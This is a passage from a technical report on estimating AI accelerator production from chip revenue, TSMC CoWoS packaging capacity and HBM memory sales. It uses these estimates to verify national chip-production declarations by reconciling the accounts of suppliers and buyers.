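The calculation also has to allow for several TPU models. Epoch AI estimates a median price of $4,100 for the v6e and $12,000 for the newer v7, so $1 billion buys about 244,000 v6e chips or 83,000 v7 chips. Google publishes little about the mix, and Epoch AI relies heavily on conversations with industry experts. An error in the mix affects estimates of computing power much less than chip counts, because the v7 is much more powerful. The same $1 billion buys about 226,000 H100-equivalents as v6e chips or 194,000 as v7 chips. Assuming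 that all the chips were v6e when they were all v7 would nearly triple the chip count but raise the estimated computing power by only 16 percent. Revenue is therefore better suited to checking a declaration of total computing power than a declaration of chip counts.

### Monte Carlo intervals

Epoch AI uses Monte Carlo simulation to combine the uncertainty in all these inputs. The simulation draws a value for each input from its assumed range, calculates a chip count, and repeats this many times. The middle result is the estimate, and the 5th and 95th percentiles form a 90 percent interval.

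A 90 percent interval for the chip count is narrower than the range between the most extreme cases. For the v6e example, suppose Google spent between $11 billion and $13 billion, each chip cost between $1,600 and $1,900 to make, and Broadcom's margin was between 50 and 65 percent. The extreme combinations give 2.0 million and 4.1 million chips, but only if all three inputs are at the ends of their ranges. If each range has a 90 percent chance of containing the true value, and the errors are independent and bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, the 90 percent interval is about 2.3 million to 3.6 million. The margin contributes about 70 percent of the variance, so better evidence about Broadcom's profits would help more than a better estimate of TPU costs.

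Epoch AI's January 2026 simulation gave these results for the third calendar quarter of 2025:

| Chip | Median | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 | 541,000 | 461,000–638,000 |
| Google TPU v6e | 729,000 | 563,000–921,000 |
| Google TPU v7 | 51,000 | 24,000–78,000 |

The TPU intervals are wider relative to their medians, as expected from a longer chain of estimates. The v7 was also just entering production, so small changes in its assumed share made a large difference.

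The simulation varies the numbers in the formula but keeps the formula itself. Epoch AI's Nvidia model, for example, sets sales of the L40, a lower-grade data center GPU, to zero, so every run attributes L40 revenue to other chips. A similar problem arises as Nvidia sells more ordinary processors on their own. If a model treated $1 billion of those sales as B300 revenue, it would count about 23,000 GPUs that don't exist, and running the simulation more times wouldn't correct the error.

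The assumed ranges can also be wrong, and the same mistake may recur every quarter. The upper limits of Epoch AI's intervals through October 2025 add up to 2.97 million Blackwell GPUs, slightly less than Huang's figure of three million. Random quarterly errors would almost never produce that result. Epoch AI suggests that its prices may be too high or that it may have assigned too much revenue to Hopper.

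### Companies that publish more, or nothing

Cambricon, a Chinese designer listed in Shanghai, reports unit counts, so much of the conversion from revenue is unnecessary. According to Epoch AI, Cambricon's 2025 annual report gives 127,673 units produced and 117,436 sold. Both totals include small chips for edge devices. Epoch AI estimates that these made up about 7,200 of the units sold, which leaves roughly 110,000 Siyuan 590 accelerators. The estimate for the small chips is rough, but even doubling it would lower the result by less than 7 percent.

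Dividing revenue by units sold gives the average price. Cambricon's average price for a Siyuan 590 rose from about 46,560 yuan in 2024 to 58,760 yuan in 2025. Epoch AI thinks Cambricon's dominant customer in 2024, probably ByteDance, got a steep discount. An analyst who divided Cambricon's 2025 revenue by the 2024 price would have estimated sales of 139,000 accelerators in 2025, 26 percent too many.

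AMD discloses less than that, since it reports data center revenue but usually doesn't split it between AI chips and ordinary processors. For the second quarter of 2025, Epoch AI could only estimate that AI chips made up 25 to 40 percent of the $3.24 billion total, or $0.8 billion to $1.3 billion. Uncertainty about price makes the chip count even less certain.

Epoch AI has no revenue model for Huawei and relies on other analysts' estimates. For 2025, these include about 805,000 Ascend chips from SemiAnalysis and 700,000 from the research firm Bernstein. The US Commerce Department's figure was 200,000, though it may cover only chips made entirely within China's supply chain. Epoch AI gives uncertainty intervals for its quarterly Huawei figures but warns readers not to take them "too literally". The intervals reflect a judgment about other analysts' estimates, and the calculations behind those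 estimates are mostly unpublished.

### Chips that revenue doesn't capture

A declaration would cover production, so a count based on sales revenue would miss chips that were made but not sold. Cambricon produced about 10,200 more units than it sold in 2025, or 8 percent of its output. Nvidia's inventory reached $32 billion in July 2026 as it prepared to launch Rubin, although that figure also includes parts and unfinished products. Nvidia's sales figures, like TSMC's accounts, don't separate output in Taiwan from output abroad.

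Chips that a company makes for itself may never appear as sales. Amazon installs its Trainium chips in its own data centers and rents out their computing time, so customers pay over the life of the chip, depending on how much they use it. Epoch AI therefore bases its count on Amazon's statement in February 2026 that it had 1.4 million Trainium2 chips in place. Outsiders can estimate the number of Google's TPUs from revenue only because Google buys them from Broadcom. If Google handled the physical design itself and ordered directly from TSMC, outsiders would lose that evidence.

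Private and state-owned companies may publish no accounts. Epoch AI thinks the designers missing from its dataset together account for less than 10 percent of the world's AI computing power. It reasons in part that people in the industry would be talking about any missing company as large as AMD's AI chip business. That makes sense for a company seeking customers and investors, but not for a state factory that secretly supplies only its own government.

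## How analysts and the Taiwanese trade press estimate packaging and memory capacity

CoWoS capacity and HBM supply each limit how many AI chips companies can make, including chips that are never recorded as sales. Because TSMC doesn't disclose its packaging capacity and memory makers don't consistently report HBM revenue separately, the public figures come from equipment suppliers, journalists, brokers and research firms, who often rely on one another.

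### From machine orders to wafers per month

Analysts also give CoWoS capacity in wafers per month, but each of these wafers carries a set of interposers rather than processors. An interposer is the layer that connects processor dies to memory stacks, and each one becomes part of one package.

Equipment makers are among the first outsiders to hear about an expansion, because TSMC has to tell them which machines it will need. In October 2024 TechPowerUp relayed a report by MoneyDJ, a Taiwanese financial news site, that TSMC had already sent suppliers its requirements for 2026 and placed orders. *傳2027年CoWoS月產能至少20萬片 設備廠苦等台積訂單分配完畢* (2026), an article in the Taiwanese trade newspaper DIGITIMES, reports that in early 2026 TSMC gave suppliers its estimate for all of 2027.

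Reporters and brokers combine what several suppliers tell them, and analysts estimate wafer capacity from the number of machines ordered. Suppose a supplier sells TSMC 50 machines that can each process 1,000 wafers a month. They would add capacity for 50,000 wafers a month if every wafer passes through such a machine once and no other step is slower, but the supplier may not know whether either condition holds. TechSpot, reporting on one forecast in late 2024, named GPTC and Scientech as the likely suppliers. Both make wet-processing equipment, so they would see orders for their own machines but not for the testing equipment that the same wafers need later. Some machines may also replace old ones or go to a different packaging process.

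Analysts also estimate capacity from floor space. In a piece that Nenni reposted on the SemiWiki forum as *CoWoS Capacity Set to Skyrocket by 2026*, the newsletter SEMI Vision calculated that a TSMC plant in Tainan had room for 40,000 to 50,000 wafers a month. It expected TSMC to divide the building among several kinds of packaging. If CoWoS got half the space, the plant would add only 20,000 to 25,000 CoWoS wafers a month.

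Some analysts visit the factories themselves. TechNews' *台積電將迎接第二波強勁成長加速期，外資力挺目標價 3,500 元* (2026) describes a report by Aletheia Capital, a research firm in Singapore that had visited all of TSMC's new factories in Taiwan. Site visits make analysts less reliant on suppliers' accounts, although a visitor can judge a building's progress more easily than the number of machines running inside it.

### Capacity, output and allocation

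Press reports often mix up four different figures:

| Figure | Meaning | Example for CoWoS |
|---|---|---|
| Installed capacity | What the machines in place could process | 65,000–75,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 |
| Planned capacity | What the company expects to be able to process later | At least 200,000 a month in 2027 |
| Output | What the lines actually processed | TSMC publishes no figure |
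| Allocation | How much of the capacity each customer gets | Nvidia 63%, Broadcom 13% in a forecast for 2025 |

The 2027 figure comes from DIGITIMES, which describes the 200,000 wafers as monthly capacity in its Chinese headline but as output in the English version, *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026). The difference matters for a production declaration because a packaging line can run below capacity. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest US designers used 99 percent of CoWoS capacity in the first quarter of 2025 but only 83 percent in the second. Other customers may have used the rest, or TSMC may have added machines faster than it could use them.

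The same number can also describe different things. TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026) gives an estimate of nearly 200,000 wafers a month for 2026, including 50,000 to 60,000 from outside packaging companies. An analyst who mistook the total for TSMC's own capacity would put TSMC about a year ahead of where the other forecasts have it.

Most forecasts give monthly capacity at the end of the year, when it is usually highest. If TSMC went from 70,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 130,000 at the end of 2026 in equal monthly steps, it could process 1.23 million wafers during 2026. Multiplying the year-end rate by 12 gives 1.56 million, which is 27 percent too high. If capacity instead stayed at 70,000 through September and then rose to 90,000, 110,000 and 130,000 in the last three months, the total for the year would be only 960,000.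 Institutional investors cited by TrendForce expect about 1.3 million for 2026, which fits a fairly steady expansion.

Allocation is harder to estimate than total capacity because each customer negotiates privately. Yang (2026) reports in *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation* that Morgan Stanley expects AMD to use more CoWoS in 2027 and Nvidia's share to fall. A smaller share needn't mean fewer chips. If Nvidia's share fell from 60 to 50 percent while total capacity rose from 130,000 to 200,000 wafers a month, its allocation would grow from 78,000 to 100,000.

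Morgan Stanley attributes the change to demand for processors that run AI agents. If ordinary server processors take up more CoWoS capacity, total capacity will become a looser upper bound on the number of AI accelerators produced. A verifier who assumed that every additional wafer carried accelerators would overestimate accelerator production.

### The forecast for the end of 2026

Estimates of TSMC's end-2026 CoWoS capacity have changed considerably. DIGITIMES published one of the main revisions in July, and Eastmoney's *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026) relayed it in more detail. The latest figure in the table comes from AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), which draws on TechNews.

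| Date | Reported by | Wafers per month | Stated basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | TechSpot | 140,000–150,000 | TSMC's talks with equipment suppliers |
| December 2024 | Nenni | 90,000–110,000 | None |
| June 2026 | TrendForce | 120,000–140,000 | Institutional investors, through a newspaper |
| July 1, 2026 | TechNews | 140,000, up from 120,000 | A forecast by the Japanese broker Mizuho |
| July 10, 2026 | Eastmoney | Above 130,000, up from a plan of 110,000 | Equipment makers |
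| September 2026 | AsiaAI.FYI | 130,000 | None |

The earliest forecast in the table is closer to the recent ones than the more cautious estimate that followed it. The cautious estimate may still have been the better one when it was made, if TSMC had cut its plans and later expanded them again.

Mizuho raised its forecast because AI was increasing demand for server processors, which is a reason for TSMC to expand but doesn't show that it did. The equipment makers, by contrast, were describing TSMC's purchases. They told DIGITIMES that a machine takes at least seven to nine months from order to shipment, so TSMC had to order by about May to receive one by the end of December. By July, TSMC had already placed most of the orders behind the 2026 figure. The forecast of 200,000 wafers for 2027 was much less certain because TSMC had not yet chosen the suppliers.

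The revision has a large effect on chip estimates. Epoch AI still lists 90,000 to 110,000 for the end of 2026, though its published estimates stop at the end of 2025 and don't depend on that range. Extending those estimates with the midpoint, 100,000, would give a capacity of 292,500 wafers for the last quarter of 2026. Using 130,000 would give 375,000, or 82,500 more.

To convert those wafers into a number of chips, Epoch AI estimates the size of the interposer from the dies and memory stacks on it, then calculates how many interposers fit on a round wafer. About 17 fit if each measures 50 by 55 millimeters. TrendForce's *TSMC Sees AI Wafer Demand Rising 11x From 2022–2026* gives a yield of 98 percent for the largest CoWoS version in production. At that yield, 82,500 wafers would be enough for almost 1.4 million packages, about three-quarters of the number of GPUs Nvidia probably sold in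 the quarter to October 2026.

TSMC itself has mostly given growth rates. *TSMC denies Intel tie-up, announces CoWoS capacity doubling for 2025 AI boom* (Chen and Li) reported its plan to double CoWoS capacity in 2025. When a JPMorgan analyst asked in October 2025 about its plans for 2026, C.C. Wei replied, "The real number, we probably update you next year" (TSMC, 2025). In May 2026, the company forecast that CoWoS capacity would grow by more than 80 percent a year from 2022 to 2027. In July, Wei described capacity only as extremely tight, according to *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (Wang, 2026).

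Analysts can't determine TSMC's capacity from its growth rate alone. Five years of 80 percent growth multiply capacity by almost 19. A capacity of 200,000 wafers a month in 2027 would therefore imply less than about 10,600 in 2022, and 260,000 would imply less than about 13,800. Both starting points are plausible given SEMI Vision's estimate of 13,000 to 16,000 for 2023. If analysts had overestimated capacity by the same percentage every year, their figures would still match TSMC's growth rate.

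### Memory

HBM estimates start from what memory makers tell investors. SK Hynix put HBM at roughly 30 percent of its revenue from DRAM, the main type of computer memory, in the third quarter of 2024 and at 40 percent in the fourth. Micron's HBM revenue passed $1 billion in its second fiscal quarter of 2025 and was nearly $2 billion two quarters later. Epoch AI divides a company's HBM revenue by its market share, as estimated by the research firm Counterpoint:

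world HBM revenue = company's HBM revenue ÷ company's share of the HBM market

If a company earns $2 billion and has 21 percent of the market, the whole market is worth $9.5 billion. This is Epoch AI's estimate for the third quarter of 2025. A share of 19 percent would give $10.5 billion and 23 percent would give $8.7 billion, so an error of two percentage points changes the result by about a tenth.

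The calculation is also partly circular. Counterpoint needs its own estimate of the total market to work out that Micron has 21 percent of it. If Epoch AI and Counterpoint use the same revenue for Micron, dividing by the share returns Counterpoint's total. The formula adds new information only when the revenue figure derived from the supplier's remarks differs from Counterpoint's.

Epoch AI checks its quarterly figures against other organizations' annual estimates. Micron has put the market at about $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025, while Goldman Sachs estimated $36 billion for 2025. Epoch AI's quarterly figures add up to $18.4 billion for 2024 and $35.1 billion for 2025, and it trusts these annual sums more than any single quarter. The agreement between Micron and Goldman Sachs would be weaker evidence if Goldman Sachs had based its estimate on Micron's.

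Dividing memory revenue by price gives an estimate of how much memory was sold. Epoch AI estimates that the HBM market was worth $11.2 billion in the fourth quarter of 2025. At $12 to $15 per gigabyte, a range that Epoch AI uses for an older generation of HBM, that would buy 750 million to 930 million gigabytes. This would be enough for 2.6 million to 3.2 million B300s, which carry 288 gigabytes each. If prices rose and the calculation still used the old range, it would overstate the number of chips.

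Analysts can also estimate HBM output from the capacity of the production lines. Suppose a memory maker runs 10,000 HBM wafers a month, each with 500 dies, and 60 percent of the dies end up in working stacks. With 12 dies per stack, it would produce 250,000 stacks a month, enough for about 31,000 accelerators with eight stacks each. With a 70 percent yield, it would produce about 292,000 stacks. This method doesn't depend on prices, but outsiders have to estimate the yield and how much of a DRAM factory is making HBM.

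### Who makes the estimates

Six firms supply many of the figures that reach the public. TrendForce and Counterpoint are market research companies. DIGITIMES runs a newspaper and a research business, SemiAnalysis sells technical analysis and data, and Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan advise investors.

| Firm | Relevant estimates | What is free | Who pays | What it discloses about its method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
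| TrendForce | HBM use by chip designer, packaging supply | News digests and selected findings | Research customers | Little about the underlying data |
| DIGITIMES | CoWoS plans, suppliers' orders | Headlines and short summaries | Subscribers, advertisers, research customers | Often only that its sources are in the supply chain |
| Counterpoint | Memory makers' market shares | Selected findings | Research customers | Little about the underlying data |
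| SemiAnalysis | Wafer shipments, HBM exports | Some articles and parts of others | Subscribers and data customers | Reasoning in articles, with the detailed models for customers |
| Morgan Stanley | CoWoS allocation | Almost nothing directly | Investment clients | Little outside client reports |
| JPMorgan | CoWoS wafers by customer | Almost nothing directly | Investment clients | Little outside client reports |

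Outsiders often see a bank's figure in a newspaper without the assumptions behind it. JPMorgan estimated that Broadcom used 96,000 CoWoS wafers in 2025, while Epoch AI estimated 81,000 for Google's TPUs. JPMorgan may have included chips that Broadcom designs for other customers, such as Meta, but Epoch AI could not check this because the bank's method isn't public.

Readers also have to distinguish TrendForce's research from its separately run news service, which summarizes other outlets. DIGITIMES similarly distinguishes its news from its research reports, such as *CoWoS與SoIC共構台積電先進封裝護城河 藉深度整合強化系統級封裝優勢* (2026).

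### Five estimates from one source

The June forecast of 120,000 to 140,000 wafers shows how one estimate can look like several. Institutional investors gave it to *Economic Daily News*, a Taiwanese newspaper, and TrendForce's news service summarized the article. The next day ad hoc news (2026) presented the same range as industry data and named TrendForce as the analyst. A reader could count the investors, the newspaper, TrendForce and ad hoc news as four agreeing sources, though TrendForce's own researchers may have had no part in producing the number. Mizuho could be a fifth, since its old and new forecasts are exactly the two ends of the range, but that may be a coincidence.

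Analysts can share a source without copying each other. Two brokers might interview different equipment makers, but those companies all learn about the expansion from TSMC. In Eastmoney's version of the July story, the equipment makers base their figures on information that TSMC released. The English version attributes the 2027 forecast to "market chatter", so a verifier who read only that version couldn't tell that the figure may come from TSMC.

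Shared sources also make an average look more reliable than it is. If five independent estimates are each typically off by 20 percent, their average is typically off by about 9 percent, but if all five copy the same estimate, the average is still typically off by 20 percent.

Epoch AI treats agreement among independently derived estimates as a reason for confidence, but at least one of its comparisons is weaker evidence because it relies on two sets of numbers from the same SemiWiki post by Nenni. Epoch AI takes capacity figures from the post and later compares its results for AMD and Google with the post's customer shares. This comparison can't confirm the capacity figure, but it can reveal a mistake in Epoch AI's estimate of how many wafers AMD used, since that estimate starts from chip sales.

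An analyst can test whether estimates share a source by tracing each number to its earliest appearance and asking who could have known it. Repeated mistakes can also reveal a shared source. For example, TMTPost's *TSMC Denies CoWoS Order Cuts, Confirms Continued Expansion* (2025) calls Mark Liu the chairman of TSMC, although C.C. Wei had taken over in 2024. Other articles with the same error probably copied it. Forecasts that change by the same amount in the same week may also share a source, unless public news explains the change.

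TrendForce puts Nvidia's share of HBM spending in 2025 at 68 percent and AMD's at 10 percent, while Epoch AI puts them at 69 and 7 percent. The differences offer some reassurance that neither simply copied the other's figures.

Capacity estimates are best tested against a quantity that doesn't come from the same suppliers. TSMC says advanced packaging makes up just under 10 percent of its revenue, which would be at most about $3.4 billion in the fourth quarter of 2025. Epoch AI's estimates imply a CoWoS capacity of about 190,000 wafers that quarter. At Epoch's prices of $12,000 to $17,000 per wafer, full use of that capacity would have earned $2.3 billion to $3.2 billion, which is consistent with TSMC's share. If the real capacity had been twice as high and TSMC had used it all, CoWoS alone would have brought in 14 to 19 percent of revenue, more than TSMC reports for all advanced packaging.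 But the price range is too wide to detect an error of 20 percent, and the revenue share still comes from TSMC.

### Who gains from a high or low figure

Many people who provide capacity figures have money at stake. Equipment makers look more valuable when investors expect large orders. Brokers use capacity forecasts to justify share-price targets. TechNews' *AI 需求強勁引爆產能擴張，花旗與高盛雙雙調高台積電目標價* (2026) reports that Citi and Goldman Sachs raised both their forecasts of TSMC's spending and their price targets. Aletheia Capital's factory visits likewise led to a higher target and a renewed "buy" recommendation. These incentives mostly favor high numbers, though the forecasts may well be right.

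Customers have a reason to exaggerate too, because asking for more capacity may get them a larger allocation. Wei told investors in July 2026 that he believed each customer's account of its demand, but that "all the truth together is not a truth". An analyst who interviews customers and adds up their expected orders could overestimate total demand, a mistake TSMC tries to avoid.

News about shortages can also help smaller companies. In October 2026 Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* passed on a TrendForce report based on supply chain sources and local media. TSMC had not confirmed the increase. A day later SETN's *台積電CoWoS將漲價2成* (2026) presented the possible increase as good news for two smaller packaging companies that might receive overflow orders.

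Low figures can also move markets. On January 15, 2025, the day before a TSMC earnings call, TrendForce's *TSMC Faces Order Cut Fears* (2025) relayed two newspaper reports about CoWoS-S, an older version of the process. One said that Nvidia was moving its orders to the newer CoWoS-L, and the other that it might cut CoWoS-S orders by as much as 80 percent. On the call, TSMC dismissed the reported cuts as rumors. The reports may still have been partly right, since Epoch AI cites later industry reports that CoWoS-S inventory built up in mid-2025 while CoWoS-L remained in short supply. A supplier to the older lines could have mistaken a real fall in its orders for a fall in total demand.

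Under an international agreement, a government would have a stronger motive to influence these figures. It could ask its chipmaker to give suppliers a low capacity forecast that matched a false declaration. Brokers and newspapers would spread the number without knowing its purpose. The chipmaker could also stop suppliers from talking. *TSMC fast-tracks CoPoS* (Chen, 2026) reports that TSMC's supply chain is already under a gag order about CoPoS, the company's next packaging technology.

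But the chipmaker would still have to order enough machines for its real capacity. It could tell suppliers that some machines were replacements or for another process, or split the orders so that no supplier saw the total. A verifier should therefore ask suppliers how many machines they delivered, and to which buildings, before asking how much capacity they think TSMC has.

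## Reconciling the accounts of suppliers and buyers

If a state understates its output, its factories will have bought and sold more than the declared chips can explain, and the gap can be calculated for each part. A declared number of chips implies a number of logic wafers (the wafers that carry processor dies), CoWoS wafers and HBM stacks, and a total amount that buyers must have spent.

Epoch AI's components dataset balances supply and use in this way for the four largest US designers of AI chips. It is meant to show which parts are scarce, but the same arithmetic can test a declaration.

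### From a declared number to parts

Epoch AI converts chips into parts with three formulas:

logic wafers = chips ÷ (chips' worth of dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

CoWoS wafers = chips ÷ (packages per wafer × packaging yield)

HBM spending = chips × gigabytes per chip × price per gigabyte ÷ packaging yield

Packaging yield appears in all three because a package that fails its test takes the attached dies and memory with it.

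Suppose a state declares one million Nvidia B300s. Each has 288 gigabytes of HBM in eight stacks, so the memory makers must have supplied at least 288 million gigabytes, whatever the factory's yields. The other quantities depend on yields. The closest yield figures come from Epoch AI's cost estimate for the B200, which, like the B300, has two dies of about 800 square millimeters. Epoch AI estimates a die yield of 40 to 70 percent, most likely 60, and a packaging yield of 65 to 95 percent.

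About 60 dies of that size fit on a wafer, enough for 30 chips. A packaging yield of 90 percent is a reasonable assumption for the B300, since TSMC improved the process during 2025. With 17 packages per CoWoS wafer, that leaves 15.3 good ones. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* puts packaging at $1,100 per chip, which implies a similar number, about 15 good packages from a $17,000 wafer.

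The table compares the parts needed for one million B300s with the parts needed for 800,000, the number a state might declare to hide a fifth of its output. Its figures assume prices of $15 per gigabyte of memory and $43,200 per finished chip.

| | One million B300s | 800,000 B300s | Who has records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers | 61,700 | 49,400 | TSMC |
| CoWoS wafers | 65,400 | 52,300 | TSMC |
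| HBM | 320 million GB, or 8.9 million stacks | 256 million GB, or 7.1 million stacks | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron |
| Payments for HBM | $4.8 billion | $3.8 billion | Memory makers, Nvidia |
| Payments for finished chips | $43.2 billion | $34.6 billion | Nvidia, server makers, cloud companies |

The million chips would have used about 43 percent of the HBM sold in the last quarter of 2025 and 34 percent of TSMC's CoWoS capacity, but only 11 percent of its 5 nm wafers. The wafer figure is also the least certain, because it depends on die yield. The chips would have needed 53,000 logic wafers at a yield of 70 percent and 93,000 at 40 percent.

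If Taiwan made the false declaration, the best evidence against it would come from abroad. The memory makers' records would show 64 million gigabytes more memory than the declared chips needed, worth almost $1 billion. Customers' records would show about $8.6 billion more spending than the declared chips would account for. TechInsights' *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 High Performance Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2025) reports eight SK Hynix memory stacks in a B200 that the firm took apart. This helps identify which supplier to ask, though one chip can't show whether Nvidia also bought memory for that model from other suppliers.

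The state could explain the surplus memory by claiming heavy losses. Turning 320 million gigabytes into only 800,000 chips would imply a packaging yield of 72 percent. That would have been believable when production of the B200 began, but it is far below the 98 percent that TrendForce has reported for the largest CoWoS version in production. The state could also say that the memory was still in a warehouse, but then it should be able to show inspectors about 1.8 million stacks.

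A verifier can't convert memory deliveries into a single number of chips without knowing which product they were for. The same 320 million gigabytes would be enough for about two million H200s, which carry 141 gigabytes each. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), by the US think tank IFP, compares the H200 with the B200. Both use stacks of eight memory dies, but the H200 has six stacks and the B200 eight, so 100,000 H200s take the memory of 75,000 B200s. The B300 uses taller stacks of 12 dies. A memory maker's records of which stacks it sold would therefore narrow down the products, unlike a total in dollars.

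### Matching the quarters

Suppliers deliver parts well before customers receive the chips. Epoch AI assumes that TSMC finishes the logic wafer ten weeks before the sale, and that the chip and its memory enter packaging eight weeks before the sale. Its sources support ranges of 8 to 14 weeks for logic, 6 to 10 for packaging and 8 to 16 for memory.

If Nvidia delivered the million B300s evenly between October and December, ten-thirteenths of the logic wafers, or 47,500, would belong to the previous quarter, because a quarter has 13 weeks. The other 14,200 would belong to the quarter of the sale. Epoch AI assigns two-thirds of the packaging and memory, or 43,600 CoWoS wafers and 213 million gigabytes, to the previous quarter. A verifier who compared the chips only with parts from October to December would find far too few parts and might wrongly conclude that the state had declared too many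 chips.

The lag matters more when production is growing fast. If CoWoS capacity doubles in a year, a two-week error in the lag changes the supply in the comparison by almost 3 percent. Another version of Epoch AI's 2025 balance uses a 16-week lag for logic, so it compares the chips with wafers from September 2024 to August 2025. That supply is roughly 3.2 million to 3.5 million wafers, while the ten-week version's estimates for calendar 2025 add up to about 3.8 million. The four designers' share of advanced wafers is 12 percent in the 16-week version and 10 percent in the ten-week version. The two versions also treat inventories differently, but the smaller wafer supply explains much of the difference in share.

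These lags are measured from the part to the sale, so they would be somewhat shorter if a declaration counted chips when they passed their final test.

### Chips that nobody has bought yet

A count based on sales needs a correction for stock:

chips made = chips sold + stock at the end − stock at the start

Companies report inventory in dollars, valued at what it cost to make. Nvidia had $21.4 billion of inventory in January 2026, made up of $3.8 billion of raw materials, $8.8 billion of unfinished products and $8.8 billion of finished ones. To estimate how many chips the finished goods included, Epoch AI first subtracts 700,000 older H200s, which Reuters had reported as unsold. At $3,480 each, they account for about $2.45 billion, leaving $6.35 billion. If three-quarters of the remaining chips were B300s and the rest B200s, and a B300 cost $1,440 more because of its extra memory, Nvidia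 had about 850,000 B300s and B200s in total. But finished goods may include networking equipment and other products. If those made up a quarter of the $8.8 billion, the estimate would fall to about 555,000.

Both figures are large compared with the 4.5 million chips that Epoch AI estimates Nvidia sold in all of 2025. But Nvidia started the year with some stock, so only the increase in stock counts toward that year's production.

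Unfinished products are harder to convert because some contain only a processor die and others already have memory attached. Epoch AI assumes that 70 percent of Nvidia's unfinished products had reached packaging, with a range of 55 to 82 percent. Nvidia reports its stock as of late January, so Epoch AI's figures for each year include a few weeks of production from the next.

The H200 shows how far sales and production can diverge. IFP cites sales of only 23,000 H100s and H200s in the last quarter of 2025. Epoch AI assigns 18 percent of the unsold H200s to that quarter, or 126,000 chips that Nvidia finished but did not sell. The 18 percent is a guess based on when Nvidia was switching to newer chips, but a verifier who looked only at revenue would have missed nearly all of this production. Nvidia made another 250,000 H200s in early 2026, mostly intended for Chinese customers.

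Designers' accounts also vary in usefulness. AMD's finished goods were worth $2.5 billion in March 2026, and Epoch AI can say only that AI chips made up 15 to 70 percent of them. Google and Amazon leave unfinished chips with their manufacturing partners, so their own accounts are no help in estimating those chips. Epoch AI extrapolates from earlier production instead and acknowledges that it probably understates what the two companies use.

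Write-downs need a separate correction. A company writes down its inventory when it no longer expects to sell it for what it cost. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a license to export Nvidia's H20 chips to China. Epoch AI traces $1.9 billion of the resulting loss to H20s that Nvidia had already made. Dividing that amount by the manufacturing cost per chip gives 600,000 to 700,000 chips, which matches press reports of how many were left unsold. No customer had paid for them, but TSMC and the memory makers had delivered all the parts for them, some in late 2024.

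Estimating production from a financial charge can give too high a count if the charge includes purchase obligations, which are promises to buy parts. Nvidia (2025) reported a $4.5 billion charge for both excess stock and purchase obligations. An analyst who divided the whole charge by the cost of an H20 would have counted around 1.5 million chips, more than twice as many as existed. According to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of a regulatory filing, Nvidia's supply commitments have since risen from $279 billion to $390 billion. These commitments are some indication of future output, but they don't measure what a factory has already made.

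A company may also sell chips after writing them down. AMD wrote down $800 million of its MI308X, another chip for China, and reversed $360 million of that when it received export licenses and sold some of the chips. Epoch AI counts those chips at the time AMD made them and leaves them out of later sales to avoid counting them twice.

### What the four designers left over in 2025

After these corrections, Epoch AI compares the parts that the four designers used with the estimated world supply. The amounts in the last column are calculated from Epoch AI's percentages.

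| 2025 | Four designers | Nvidia alone | Unattributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | About 90% | 69% | About $3.5 billion |
| CoWoS | About 87% | 59% | About 84,000 wafers |
| Advanced logic wafers | About 10% | 7% | About 3.4 million wafers |

The residual, or unattributed part, is the estimated supply minus the amount that Epoch AI can assign to known chips. For logic wafers, it is mostly phone and computer processors. The HBM and CoWoS residuals are small enough to be informative, but assuming HBM costs $15 per gigabyte, the leftover HBM would still be enough for about 730,000 B300s.

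According to Epoch AI, a residual may contain parts for designers it doesn't track, unused capacity, stock held by companies further up the supply chain, and errors in its own estimates. The mix differs between HBM and CoWoS because Epoch AI measures HBM supply as memory makers' sales and CoWoS supply as capacity. Someone must have bought all the HBM, unless the estimate of total sales is wrong, whereas an idle packaging line adds to the CoWoS residual. Unattributed HBM is therefore better evidence of an unknown chipmaker than unattributed packaging is.

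Small errors have a large effect on the residual. The four designers used about $31.5 billion of HBM in 2025. If Epoch AI's memory prices were 5 percent too low, the true figure would be $1.6 billion higher, and the residual would shrink by almost half. Epoch AI still thinks the annual residuals are probably real. In its simulations for 2025, the four designers' use exceeded the entire HBM supply only about 5 percent of the time and almost never exceeded the CoWoS supply.

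Estimates for single quarters are less reliable. The four designers seem to have used 97 percent of the world's HBM in the last quarter of 2025, leaving a residual of about $340 million. But Epoch AI had to decide when Nvidia bought the memory in its January inventory, and it assigned most of it to that quarter. Moving a few hundred million dollars of those purchases to the summer would double the residual. Even a residual near zero wouldn't prove that no one else was making AI chips, because an overestimate of the known designers' use can hide a smaller buyer's purchases.

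### The memory rush of December 2024

Epoch AI could not attribute 36 percent of the world's HBM, worth about $2.65 billion, for the fourth quarter of 2024. (Its FAQ gives 38 percent.) This is probably because Chinese companies were stockpiling memory before they lost access to it.

The US government announced export controls on HBM on December 2 and required full compliance by December 31. In SemiAnalysis's *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimate that Samsung shipped seven million stacks to China between those dates. They estimate that China bought 13 million stacks in total, including earlier shipments and those from other suppliers.

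Epoch AI checked whether a rush of that size fits its residual. It assumed 16 gigabytes per stack, because Huawei's Ascend 910B has 64 gigabytes in four stacks. Seven million stacks would then hold 112 million gigabytes, worth $1.3 billion to $1.7 billion at $12 to $15 per gigabyte. Samsung's December shipments would account for 50 to 63 percent of the residual, or 76 to 95 percent if each stack held 24 gigabytes.

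According to Epoch AI's figures, the four designers used only 64 to 68 percent of the world's HBM throughout 2024. The unattributed residual was therefore about a third in every quarter, and the percentage alone would not have alerted anyone. In dollars, the residual grew from at most $1.8 billion in the third quarter to $2.65 billion in the fourth, as the market grew from $4.9 billion to $7.5 billion. The clearest sign came in the first quarter of 2025, when the residual fell to 15 percent, or about $940 million. A verifier who watched the residual in real time would have had little reason to single out December until that spring.

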